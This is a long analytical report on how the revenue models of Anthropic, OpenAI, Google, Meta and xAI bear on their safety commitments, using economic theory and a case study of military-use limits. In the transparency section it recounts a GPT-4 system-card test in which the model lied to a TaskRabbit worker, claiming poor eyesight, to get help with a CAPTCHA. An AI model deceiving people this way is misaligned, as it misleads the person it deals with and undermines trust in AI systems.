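# Which AI safety commitments survive because they match the revenue model

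## How do the leading AI companies earn money, and what safety promises have they made?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are American companies that train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. These models learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. The same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or plan a biological attack, and many researchers fear that stronger models will act in ways nobody intended. In response, the companies have publicly promised to forbid certain uses, test models before selling them, release them gradually, publish their findings and, in a few cases, stop development.

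A safety commitment here means a public promise by an AI company to do or refrain from something in order to reduce harm. The companies made most of these promises voluntarily, when few laws required anything similar, and money may help explain why the promises have lasted. A company that earns fees from banks and software firms has different reasons to keep its promises than one that sells advertising. A company's revenue model, meaning its mix of income sources, differs a good deal across the five companies.

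### Anthropic and OpenAI

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and it earns its money from Claude. Outsiders had to piece together its finances from leaks and executives' remarks until it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company offers shares to the public. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, 2026). Revenue for the third quarter alone was $16.96 billion, more than in the whole first half (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

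Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered usage. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra that draws on the amended filing, puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, with 79 percent ($26.3 billion) from usage charges and 21 percent ($6.9 billion) from subscriptions. Much of the metered business runs through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets other companies' software use a model that stays on Anthropic's servers. The customer's program sends text to the model and receives text back, and Anthropic bills for each token, a fragment of a word. Opus 5.5, one of its models for difficult work, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, may read a whole collection of source files, edit some of them, run tests and try again, which takes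 many calls to the model. A customer's bill can therefore rise steeply even if no additional employees use the product.

A reasonable guess is that businesses supply three quarters or more of this revenue, though neither split in the filing fully separates them from consumers. Subscriptions include both the seats that companies buy for their staff and the $20 monthly plan for individuals, and individuals can also pay for usage beyond their plan's limits. The breakdown by customer size gives a better estimate. By Sacra's account, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 30, 2026, and together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue in that period. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The large customers include some "prosumers", individuals who buy at a professional scale, as Rijo points out, but the smaller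 customers must also include many small firms. Before the filing, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* had said only that enterprise customers and Claude Code together generated more than half of revenue.

About 250 customers each spent more than $10 million over the twelve months. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none accounted for more than a tenth.

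Costs have risen too. Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, as Nolan noted in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and a $974 million operating profit turned into a $567 million operating loss. Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, along with a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. It has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, of which $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months of September 30. The company now has public shareholders, and Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed its offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or roughly $93.5 billion.

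OpenAI's finances are harder to see because the draft prospectus it sent US regulators in June 2026 is confidential. The available figures come from executives and from documents or people that reporters have found. They are probably about right, but they don't carry the legal weight of a prospectus. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* gives revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024 and $13.07 billion for 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* gives $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, based on shareholder documents, and Sacra's *OpenAI* gives $6.7 billion for the second. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives $10 billion for the third, based on one unnamed person.

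OpenAI began as a research lab, became famous for a consumer product, ChatGPT, and has spent 2026 turning into a business supplier. Individuals can pay $8 a month for ChatGPT Go, $20 for Plus or as much as $500 for the top version of Pro. Companies buy seats for their staff and pay by the token for the API and for Codex, a programming agent that competes with Claude Code. Microsoft licenses the models. In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, Dresser (2026), then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote that enterprise customers made up more than 40 percent of revenue by April. She expected business revenue to equal consumer revenue by the end of the year.

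In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue after a "60-40" split at the start of the year, according to a person at the meeting cited in TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at a *Wall Street Journal* conference on November 4 that most of the company's revenue came from enterprise sales. Reuters reported his remarks, which appear in Chinese in 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026). Nobody at the company has given an exact percentage, so "most" could mean 51 percent or 65 percent.

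Advertising is the newest source of revenue. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they brought in about $1 billion of its $40 billion in annualized revenue, so it is not yet mainly an advertising company. Ad revenue could grow, because ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November and only a small fraction of them subscribe.

Anthropic and OpenAI count some sales through partners differently, so their revenue totals are not directly comparable. OpenAI's three quarters add up to $22.4 billion, which makes Anthropic look about 50% larger, but some of that gap comes from the difference in accounting. Suppose a business pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider and the provider keeps $20 (the amounts are invented). Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, whereas OpenAI records $80 of revenue for some of its partner sales. Francine McKenna, an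 accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), traces the difference to which party controls the relationship with the client, and regards neither method as necessarily wrong. Buyers who come through a cloud provider are mostly businesses, so Anthropic's method would also make businesses' share of OpenAI's revenue look somewhat larger.

### Google, Meta and xAI

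For the other three companies, AI models are one product inside a much bigger business. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported about $350 billion in revenue in its 2024 annual report. Advertising brought in about $265 billion, roughly three quarters of that, and Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and software, brought in about $43 billion. Cloud has grown faster than advertising since then. Gemini, Google's family of models, contributes to revenue from both. Google builds it into the search engine that carries the ads and sells it to businesses by the token, much as Anthropic sells Claude.

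Google also earns from Anthropic directly. It has invested in the company, offers Claude to its cloud customers alongside Gemini, and supplies a large part of the computing that Claude runs on. Rijo reports that Anthropic, in its amended prospectus, put its commitment to Google's cloud at about $121.3 billion. So when a bank switches from Gemini to Claude, Google may lose a sale but still collect some of the money.

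Meta earned nearly 98 percent of its $164.5 billion in 2024 revenue from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other services, according to its annual report. That helps explain why it began giving away its Llama models as open weights in July 2023, a choice that would have been strange for Anthropic. Weights are the billions of numbers a model acquires in training. When they are open, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended the policy in a public letter in July 2024, arguing in part that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models.

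xAI has changed shape more than any of the others. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, merged it with X, the social network formerly named Twitter, in March 2025, and sold the combined company to SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026. The AI business earns from subscriptions to Grok and to X, from advertising on X and from API fees. Its parent also earns from rocket launches and from Starlink, a satellite internet service, so Grok does not have to pay its own way in the manner that Claude does.

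Governments also buy from these companies. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is small compared with the commercial figures.

### What the companies have promised

The promises fall into four broad families, plus the promise to stop, which is different enough to stand alone.

Usage bans are the most familiar safety promise. Each company has a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with its models. Anthropic, for example, forbids customers to use Claude to help make biological or chemical weapons. Enforcing such a policy can mean turning away paying customers. Anthropic has estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or its commercial terms contributed 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That works out at around $2 billion. The estimate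 also covers ordinary breaches of contract, so the share from dangerous uses is smaller, perhaps far smaller.

How a company distributes a model determines what it can do when someone violates its usage policy. A company that sells access through an API can watch for suspicious requests and close the user's account. Meta also attached an acceptable use policy to Llama, but it has no account to close when someone runs the model on their own computer.

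Evaluations, the next family, are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers might check whether a model gives a novice real help in growing a pathogen, or whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a company's network unaided. In its May 2024 safety framework, Google said it aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Fine-tuning is the further training that shapes a model after its main run.

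In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a few vetted users, or offers the public a weaker version, and widens access later. In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, an early text generator, citing the risk of mass-produced fake news and spam. It released the full model in November. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5.1 in a related way. According to Sacra, Mythos uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which the company sells generally, but it has different safeguards and is available only to participants in trusted programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

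Transparency promises concern what a company publishes, usually a system card or model card. This document is released with a model and describes the model's abilities, the tests its makers ran and the risks they found. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes a test in which the model messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model pretended to have poor eyesight.

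Another safety promise is the pause commitment, under which a company stops training or releasing models until adequate safeguards exist. Anthropic made the best-known one in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It said that if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures, it would stop training more powerful models until the measures caught up. A usage ban loses a company some customers and a staged release delays a product, but a pause could leave the company with nothing new to sell while it still had to pay for computing.

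The RSP is a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which model abilities would be dangerous and what it will do when they appear. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned investors in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in the current RSP.

### The main rounds of promises

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House on July 21, 2023. xAI, which had announced its existence only that month, did not take part. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models before release to find weaknesses, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to guard unreleased weights against theft. They also promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help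 users recognize AI-generated images and audio, and publish reports on what each major new model could and could not do. Finally, they agreed to research AI's social risks and to use AI against problems such as disease.

Several of the promises in the text covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies intended the whole arrangement to last until laws on the same subjects came into force. The text contains no promise to pause and no list of forbidden uses. Usage bans have come mostly from the companies' own policies.

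The pause entered a joint document ten months later, when sixteen companies, this time including all five covered here, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. Each company agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not. Each also agreed to publish its framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies chose their own thresholds, though governments and outside experts could have a say. Signatories could also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, if the harm was out of proportion to the public benefit.

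Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before the AI Seoul Summit. Meta published its framework in February 2025, and xAI released a draft the same month. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with safety frameworks by December 2025.

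All five companies in the table below put their names to the Seoul text. Their customers have rather little in common.

| Company | Main revenue sources | Latest mix | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage fees from businesses and programmers; subscriptions | 79% usage, 21% subscriptions (first nine months of 2026) | Company prospectus, by way of Sacra |
| OpenAI | Business plans, API and Codex; ChatGPT subscriptions; advertising since 2026 | More than half from businesses; advertising about one fortieth (August 2026) | Executives' statements and press reports, including TNW |
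| Google | Advertising; cloud services; subscriptions and devices | About 76% advertising, 12% cloud (2024) | Alphabet's annual report |
| Meta | Advertising | Nearly 98% advertising (2024) | Meta's annual report |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Grok and X subscriptions; advertising on X; API fees; the parent's launch and satellite internet business | No percentage split | Public descriptions of its products and of the mergers |

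## How can one tell whether a promise fits a company's revenue?

The five companies earn their money so differently that the same promise can pay for itself at one of them and lose money at another. A simple test compares what a company gains by keeping a promise with what it gives up. Call P the revenue that the promise protects, such as fees from customers who would leave if the company broke it. L is the legal and accident losses that the company can expect to avoid, with each possible loss multiplied by its probability. F is the revenue the company forgoes, and C is the cost of compliance, for instance the salaries of testers. The promise is incentive-compatible when

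P + L ≥ F + C

and costly when the right-hand side is larger. Each letter measures the difference between keeping the promise and breaking it, over the same period. All four count only money that reaches or leaves the company, so harm to outsiders matters here only if somebody makes the company pay for it or customers leave because of it.

Economists use "incentive-compatible" in a narrower sense. In mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules for auctions, votes and insurance markets, a set of rules is incentive-compatible if every participant does best by truthfully reporting what they want or know. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, nobody can gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them. This report uses the term more loosely, for a promise that a company would keep out of self-interest alone.

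### Two invented examples

Suppose an AI company has promised not to train its models on customers' data. (Every number in this example and the next is invented.) Businesses pay it $6 billion a year and consumers pay it $1 billion. Training on either group's data would be worth $150 million a year, so F is $150 million for each group. For simplicity, L and C are zero. Breaking its promise to businesses would lose the company 10 percent of its revenue from them, or $600 million, so it keeps that promise. Consumers are less likely to leave, and breaking the promise to them would lose only 2 percent of the revenue from them, or $20 million. The company would gain $130 million overall by training on consumers' data, so it breaks its promise to them.

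If consumer revenue grows to $8 billion, two percent of it is $160 million, and keeping the promise is again more profitable than breaking it, even if the company's ethics haven't changed. This assumes the data is still worth $150 million. Eight times the revenue probably means more users and more data, and if the data's value also grew eightfold, to $1.2 billion, keeping the promise would still be the less profitable choice. The test is also useful only when the gap is large, because no finance department could predict customer departures well enough to tell $160 million from $150 million, though it might well tell $600 million from $150 million.

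In the second example, a company could hold back a new model for three months to finish its safety work, losing $400 million a month in sales, or $1.2 billion in all. The work would cut the chance of an accident that costs the company $5 billion from, say, 6 percent to 2 percent. That four-point cut is worth 0.04 × $5 billion, or $200 million, so a company that cared only about revenue would release the model without waiting. The delay would break even if half a month were enough to achieve the same cut in risk, or if the accident would cost the company $30 billion.

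That $5 billion is only the company's own share of the damage. If the accident would do $50 billion of harm in total, the delay would be worth $2 billion to society, well above its cost, but the company would still lose a billion dollars by waiting. This mismatch is greatest for the worst disasters, because a company cannot lose more than everything it has. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Even human extinction adds no more to L than the value of the firm multiplied by the probability.

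### Why sincere promises decay

Executives can make a promise sincerely and later find that it no longer pays, sometimes because the company's finances have changed. Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so delaying a new model by a month now puts far more money at stake.

Promises can also break down when nothing unexpected happens. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed this for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, and economists call the problem time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. If people believed this, they would stay away. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the government's better choice, and people who foresee this build anyway.

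When the government makes its plan, tomorrow's policy has two effects. It changes what happens tomorrow, and it changes what people do today in anticipation. By the time tomorrow comes, people have already made today's decisions, so the government has only the first effect left to consider, and a different policy looks best. Kydland and Prescott stress that this policymaker isn't short-sighted. The result also doesn't depend on a conflict between the government and its citizens, or on an unforeseen shock, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which accompanied their Nobel prize.

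An AI company's promise to pause has much the same structure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the promise attracts researchers and investors and makes regulators more patient, which together is worth $300 million to the company. Keeping the promise later would cost $200 million and preserve $50 million of future trust. On the day of the announcement, making and keeping the promise looks profitable, with $350 million of benefits against $200 million of costs. But by the time the company has to pause, the researchers have joined and the investors have paid. Pausing would now cost $200 million to preserve only $50 million, so the company breaks its promise. If the researchers and investors had foreseen this, the company might never have gained the $300 million.

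The usual remedy is to make breaking the promise expensive. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants the seller to believe he won't pay more than $16,000. His word alone doesn't prove it. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to take him seriously. Economists call this a credible commitment. Schelling also saw that the seller could defeat the commitment by paying the third party to cancel the bet.

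Most voluntary AI promises don't even have a third party. A company can usually rewrite its own frontier safety framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper comparing systems of AI governance, rates accountability under the companies' voluntary commitments as failing and notes that the companies revise them unilaterally. In *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences observed that commitments that are easy to reverse won't win large concessions from the other side. On that reasoning, a regulator or a worried researcher shouldn't give up much in exchange for a policy that the company can soon change.

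A promise is a stronger commitment in a contract than in a blog post. Schelling pointed out that a corporation's "right" to be sued is its power to make a promise, because nobody would lend to or trade with a corporation they couldn't sue. If an AI company writes its data promise into a contract with a bank, the bank can claim damages for a breach, which raises L. Most readers of a blog post have no such claim, though a company that misleads its customers may still break consumer protection law.

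Repeat business also gives a company a reason to keep its promises. Schelling argued that many agreements hold only because each side values future agreements more than the gain from cheating once. A company that renews a bank's contract every year has a lot of future business to lose. But a promise to pause may be tested only once, when breaking it is most tempting. Schelling suggested dividing a large promise into small steps so that each side could test the other's good faith at little risk. An AI company could, for example, hold every release for a week of outside testing. Customers would then have seen it repeatedly accept small losses of revenue before it faced a large one.

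### Cheap talk and costly signals

Even a sincere company has trouble proving that it is sincere. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) analyzes statements that do not directly affect anybody's payoff. In its example, an applicant, Sally, knows her own ability, and an employer has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

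An AI company that says it is devoted to safety is mostly in the position of the second Sally, because careful and careless companies alike want customers and regulators to think they are careful. Farrell and Rabin also describe an intermediate case, in which the speaker is tempted to exaggerate only somewhat. Vague statements can then be believable where precise ones would not be. This may be partly why so many safety promises are vague, although cautious lawyers would produce the same result.

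A costly signal is more convincing because someone who didn't mean it would be reluctant to send it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in an October 2023 brief, which defined costly signals as statements or actions that hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if they back down. The brief described four ways to send one, and two of them, sinking costs and tying hands, are older than the AI debate. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, explains that sunk costs are gone whatever the sender does next, while a sender who ties their hands loses something only if they renege.

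The difference matters a good deal for whether a promise lasts. A company that builds an expensive testing laboratory shows that it was serious when it built it. But the money is spent whether or not testing continues, so it gives the company no direct reason to keep testing next year. (The laboratory does help indirectly by making tests cheaper, which lowers C.) A promise to refund customers after a breach costs nothing at first, but it directly affects the later decision whether to break the promise. CSET counts public commitments to test AI models as a way of tying hands, which seems right only if somebody would notice a missed test and make the company suffer for it.

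CSET's other two mechanisms are instalment costs and reducible costs. A company incurs instalment costs over time, for instance by submitting to continued verification, so it can decide to stop at each annual budget. Reducible costs come up front, but the company can recover them later. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand. If customers eventually pay more for such models, the spending becomes an ordinary investment rather than a sacrifice. This helps the promise survive but makes it weaker evidence of the company's principles.

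### What buyers can check

A promise that buyers cannot check protects little revenue, however much they care about it. In the data example, the company stood to lose $600 million because its business customers would find out if it broke the promise. If they had only a one-in-five chance of finding out, the expected loss would fall to $120 million. That is less than the $150 million the data is worth, so the company would break the promise. The chance of discovery has to reach 25 percent before keeping the promise pays.

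Schelling wrote that "fulfillment is not always observable". People often deal with this by tying a bargain to something they can see. An employer who can't measure a salesperson's effort pays a commission on sales, though this can also reward pushiness. A customer of an AI company can see whether a chatbot displays advertisements and whether a system card has been published. But without an auditor or a leak, the customer can't see what went into a training run or whether the safety team had enough time. Companies may therefore put their effort into the visible part of a promise, for example by publishing a long system card after hurried tests.

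Outside researchers face the same difficulty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from seven companies in 2023 and then extended to others. It concluded that future commitments need clear definitions and ways for the public to verify them. Without these, a company may score low because it did little or only because it published little.

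### Can profit carry safety?

People who expect profit to support safety start by looking at a company's customers. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes four ways to make money from AI: selling to businesses, selling to governments, selling to consumers, and using models internally, such as to target advertisements better. Businesses and governments tend to be more risk-averse. Consumers often know less about what they are buying, and some of the risk from their use falls on other people. Internal use is the hardest for outsiders to see.

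CNAS recommends several policies that would give safety more commercial value. Clear liability rules would make companies pay for more of the damage they cause, which raises L. Insurers could charge careless companies more. Governments could require safety when they buy, which raises P, and disclosure rules would help other customers do the same. Cybersecurity offers some support for this view, since companies began spending heavily on protection as break-ins became more expensive. Anthropic may already earn something from its caution. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to the company's brand.

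The opposing argument is that investors limit how much revenue a safety-minded company can forgo. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, and the people who supply them expect a return. If the company forgoes too much, they can back a rival instead, so it must either act like its competitors or fall behind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes a similar collective action problem, in which even well-meaning companies cannot afford better practices on their own.

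Some of the commentary on Anthropic's share offering fits this argument. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Morningstar advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic downplayed its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his account, the company also won't slow frontier AI development alone and wants most such measures to apply across the industry.

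The strongest form of the argument about capital goes too far, though. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and that its founders will largely keep control. That money would cover the purchase commitments and leases due within a year, so investors couldn't have quickly forced the company to act. But Anthropic's total commitments are far larger, and the pressure could return if revenue falls short of expectations. Google can fund a good deal of caution from its advertising profits.

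The two sides are often talking about different promises. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its records. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger grow a pathogen, since the bank would bear little of the harm. Customers can therefore fund a fair amount of the safety work that protects them. Protecting strangers depends far more on liability, and even under strict liability a long delay might lose money, as the second example showed.

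### Sorting promises before the outcome is known

The test is easy to misuse. Someone might see a company keep an expensive promise, infer that its reputation was worth more than the expense, and conclude that revenue explains the decision. If the company had broken the promise, the same person could have inferred that its reputation was worth less. This reasoning is circular and fits either outcome.

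To avoid circular reasoning, one has to sort promises by facts that people could have known before the company decided. These include which customers the promise affected, how much they paid, whether they could check compliance and whether any contract or law gave them a remedy. Reputation can count toward P only if earlier evidence supports it, such as buyers who demanded the promise in their contracts or left a competitor that had broken a similar one. Reliable figures are scarce for most of the period because Anthropic's detailed accounts became public only in October 2026, so in many cases one can only judge which side of the formula was larger. CNAS's division into markets is a helpful starting point because it is based on who the buyers are. However, it dates from May 2026, when companies had already revised some of their promises, so it can't count as a prediction of those revisions.

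The outcomes need definitions too. For example, a company might promise to test every new model for thirty days before release. It has kept the promise if it still does this, and narrowed it if it now tests only its largest models or has added exceptions. It has replaced the promise if it offers a different one instead, such as a published risk report, and dropped it if it withdraws the promise, or plainly acts against it, and offers no replacement. The promise was never carried out if it stayed on the website but the company never set up the tests. A promise that has not yet required the company to give anything up may count as kept, but it is weak evidence for any theory, as with a promised pause that no company has yet had reason to begin.

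Several kinds of case would count against the revenue explanation. A company might keep a promise for years at a clear loss, with no law requiring it, or drop one that its biggest customers valued and could check. Two companies with similar customers might treat the same promise in opposite ways. A company's income might also shift from businesses to advertisers while the promises that this shift should have weakened stay the same. One such case could be a management mistake, but several among only five companies would be hard to dismiss.

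A good match between promises and revenue could still mislead, because executives choose both their promises and their customers. Executives who care about safety may prefer to sell to banks and hospitals, which will pay for it, and their convictions would then explain both the revenue and the promise. The order of events can help somewhat in telling whether revenue or conviction explains a promise. If a promise weakens soon after a new source of income appears, while the same people remain in charge, revenue is the more likely explanation. Conviction is more likely if the promise came first and the company turned away income that conflicted with it.

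## Why did some companies drop limits on military use while Anthropic kept two of them?

A ban on military use turns away one identifiable customer, so its cost in lost revenue is easier to estimate than that of most safety promises. Google, OpenAI and Meta loosened their bans between January 2024 and February 2025. Anthropic also loosened most of its limits, but in February 2026 it refused to give up the last two. The US government responded by trying to cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors.

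### Google, OpenAI and Meta

Google's ban resulted from its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. When this work became public in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications that Google would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai said Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

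The pledge cost Google little revenue at first. Press reports put the Maven contract at $9 million or somewhat more, and in leaked emails Google staff hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year. Even that was under 0.2 percent of Alphabet's 2018 revenue of about $137 billion, and Google badly needed the engineers who were threatening to leave. The potential loss grew in October 2018, when Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some required security certifications.

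When Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025, it could win far more government business than before. Since December 2022 it had shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Its employees also had less leverage. In April 2024 Google had fired about fifty of them over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law and human rights. It thus replaced its earlier promise with a much vaguer one that is harder to check, because outsiders can often find out whether a company builds weapons but can hardly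 judge whether its oversight is adequate.

Five months later Google received one of the Pentagon's four AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is less than 0.1% of Google's $350 billion in revenue, so the contract can't explain the change by itself. The larger market for government cloud services and politics are more likely explanations. A new administration had taken office two weeks before the deletion, and two rivals had already loosened their limits on military use.

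OpenAI had narrowed its limits first. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses along with weapons development. The revised policy still told users not to develop or use weapons but no longer mentioned the military. The company said the old wording had seemed to forbid work it approved of, such as cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The potential revenue was modest but not trivial. Microsoft had been offering OpenAI's models to government customers since June 2023, and the Pentagon had asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2024. OpenAI's first large Pentagon contract, also worth up to $200 million, came only in mid-2025. That was at most about 5 percent of OpenAI's 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion, a much bigger share than at Google. The ban also protected little revenue, because there is no sign that people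 subscribed to ChatGPT because of it.

Revenue explains Meta's case least well. The rules for Llama forbade espionage and "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". On November 4, 2024, Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and it soon extended the exception to close American allies. The ban stayed in place for everybody else, so this was another narrowed promise. Because Meta gives Llama away, it had almost nothing to gain in fees by lifting the ban. It also had almost no advertising revenue to lose, so a little political pressure could have been enough to decide the matter. Days before the announcement, the press had reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older version of Llama. Meta had good reason to show US officials that open weights could serve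 the American side as well.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic had already done military work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which recounts the dispute using emails and sworn statements. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

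Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy for these customers. By January 2026, the version that applied to the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, much of which Anthropic prohibited for ordinary customers. The policy had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But these two limits were only written rules, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical way to block prohibited uses.

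In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of the remaining restrictions but not those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, which compares the agreements, Mowshowitz calls that language "highly unusual".

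Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of any person's life, for everybody at once. A promise to obey the law would therefore permit much of what Anthropic feared. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, because current models were not reliable enough. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. Better technology could therefore remove his objection to these weapons, but not his objection to surveillance.

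Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Alternatively, Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He publicly refused on February 26, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

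At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

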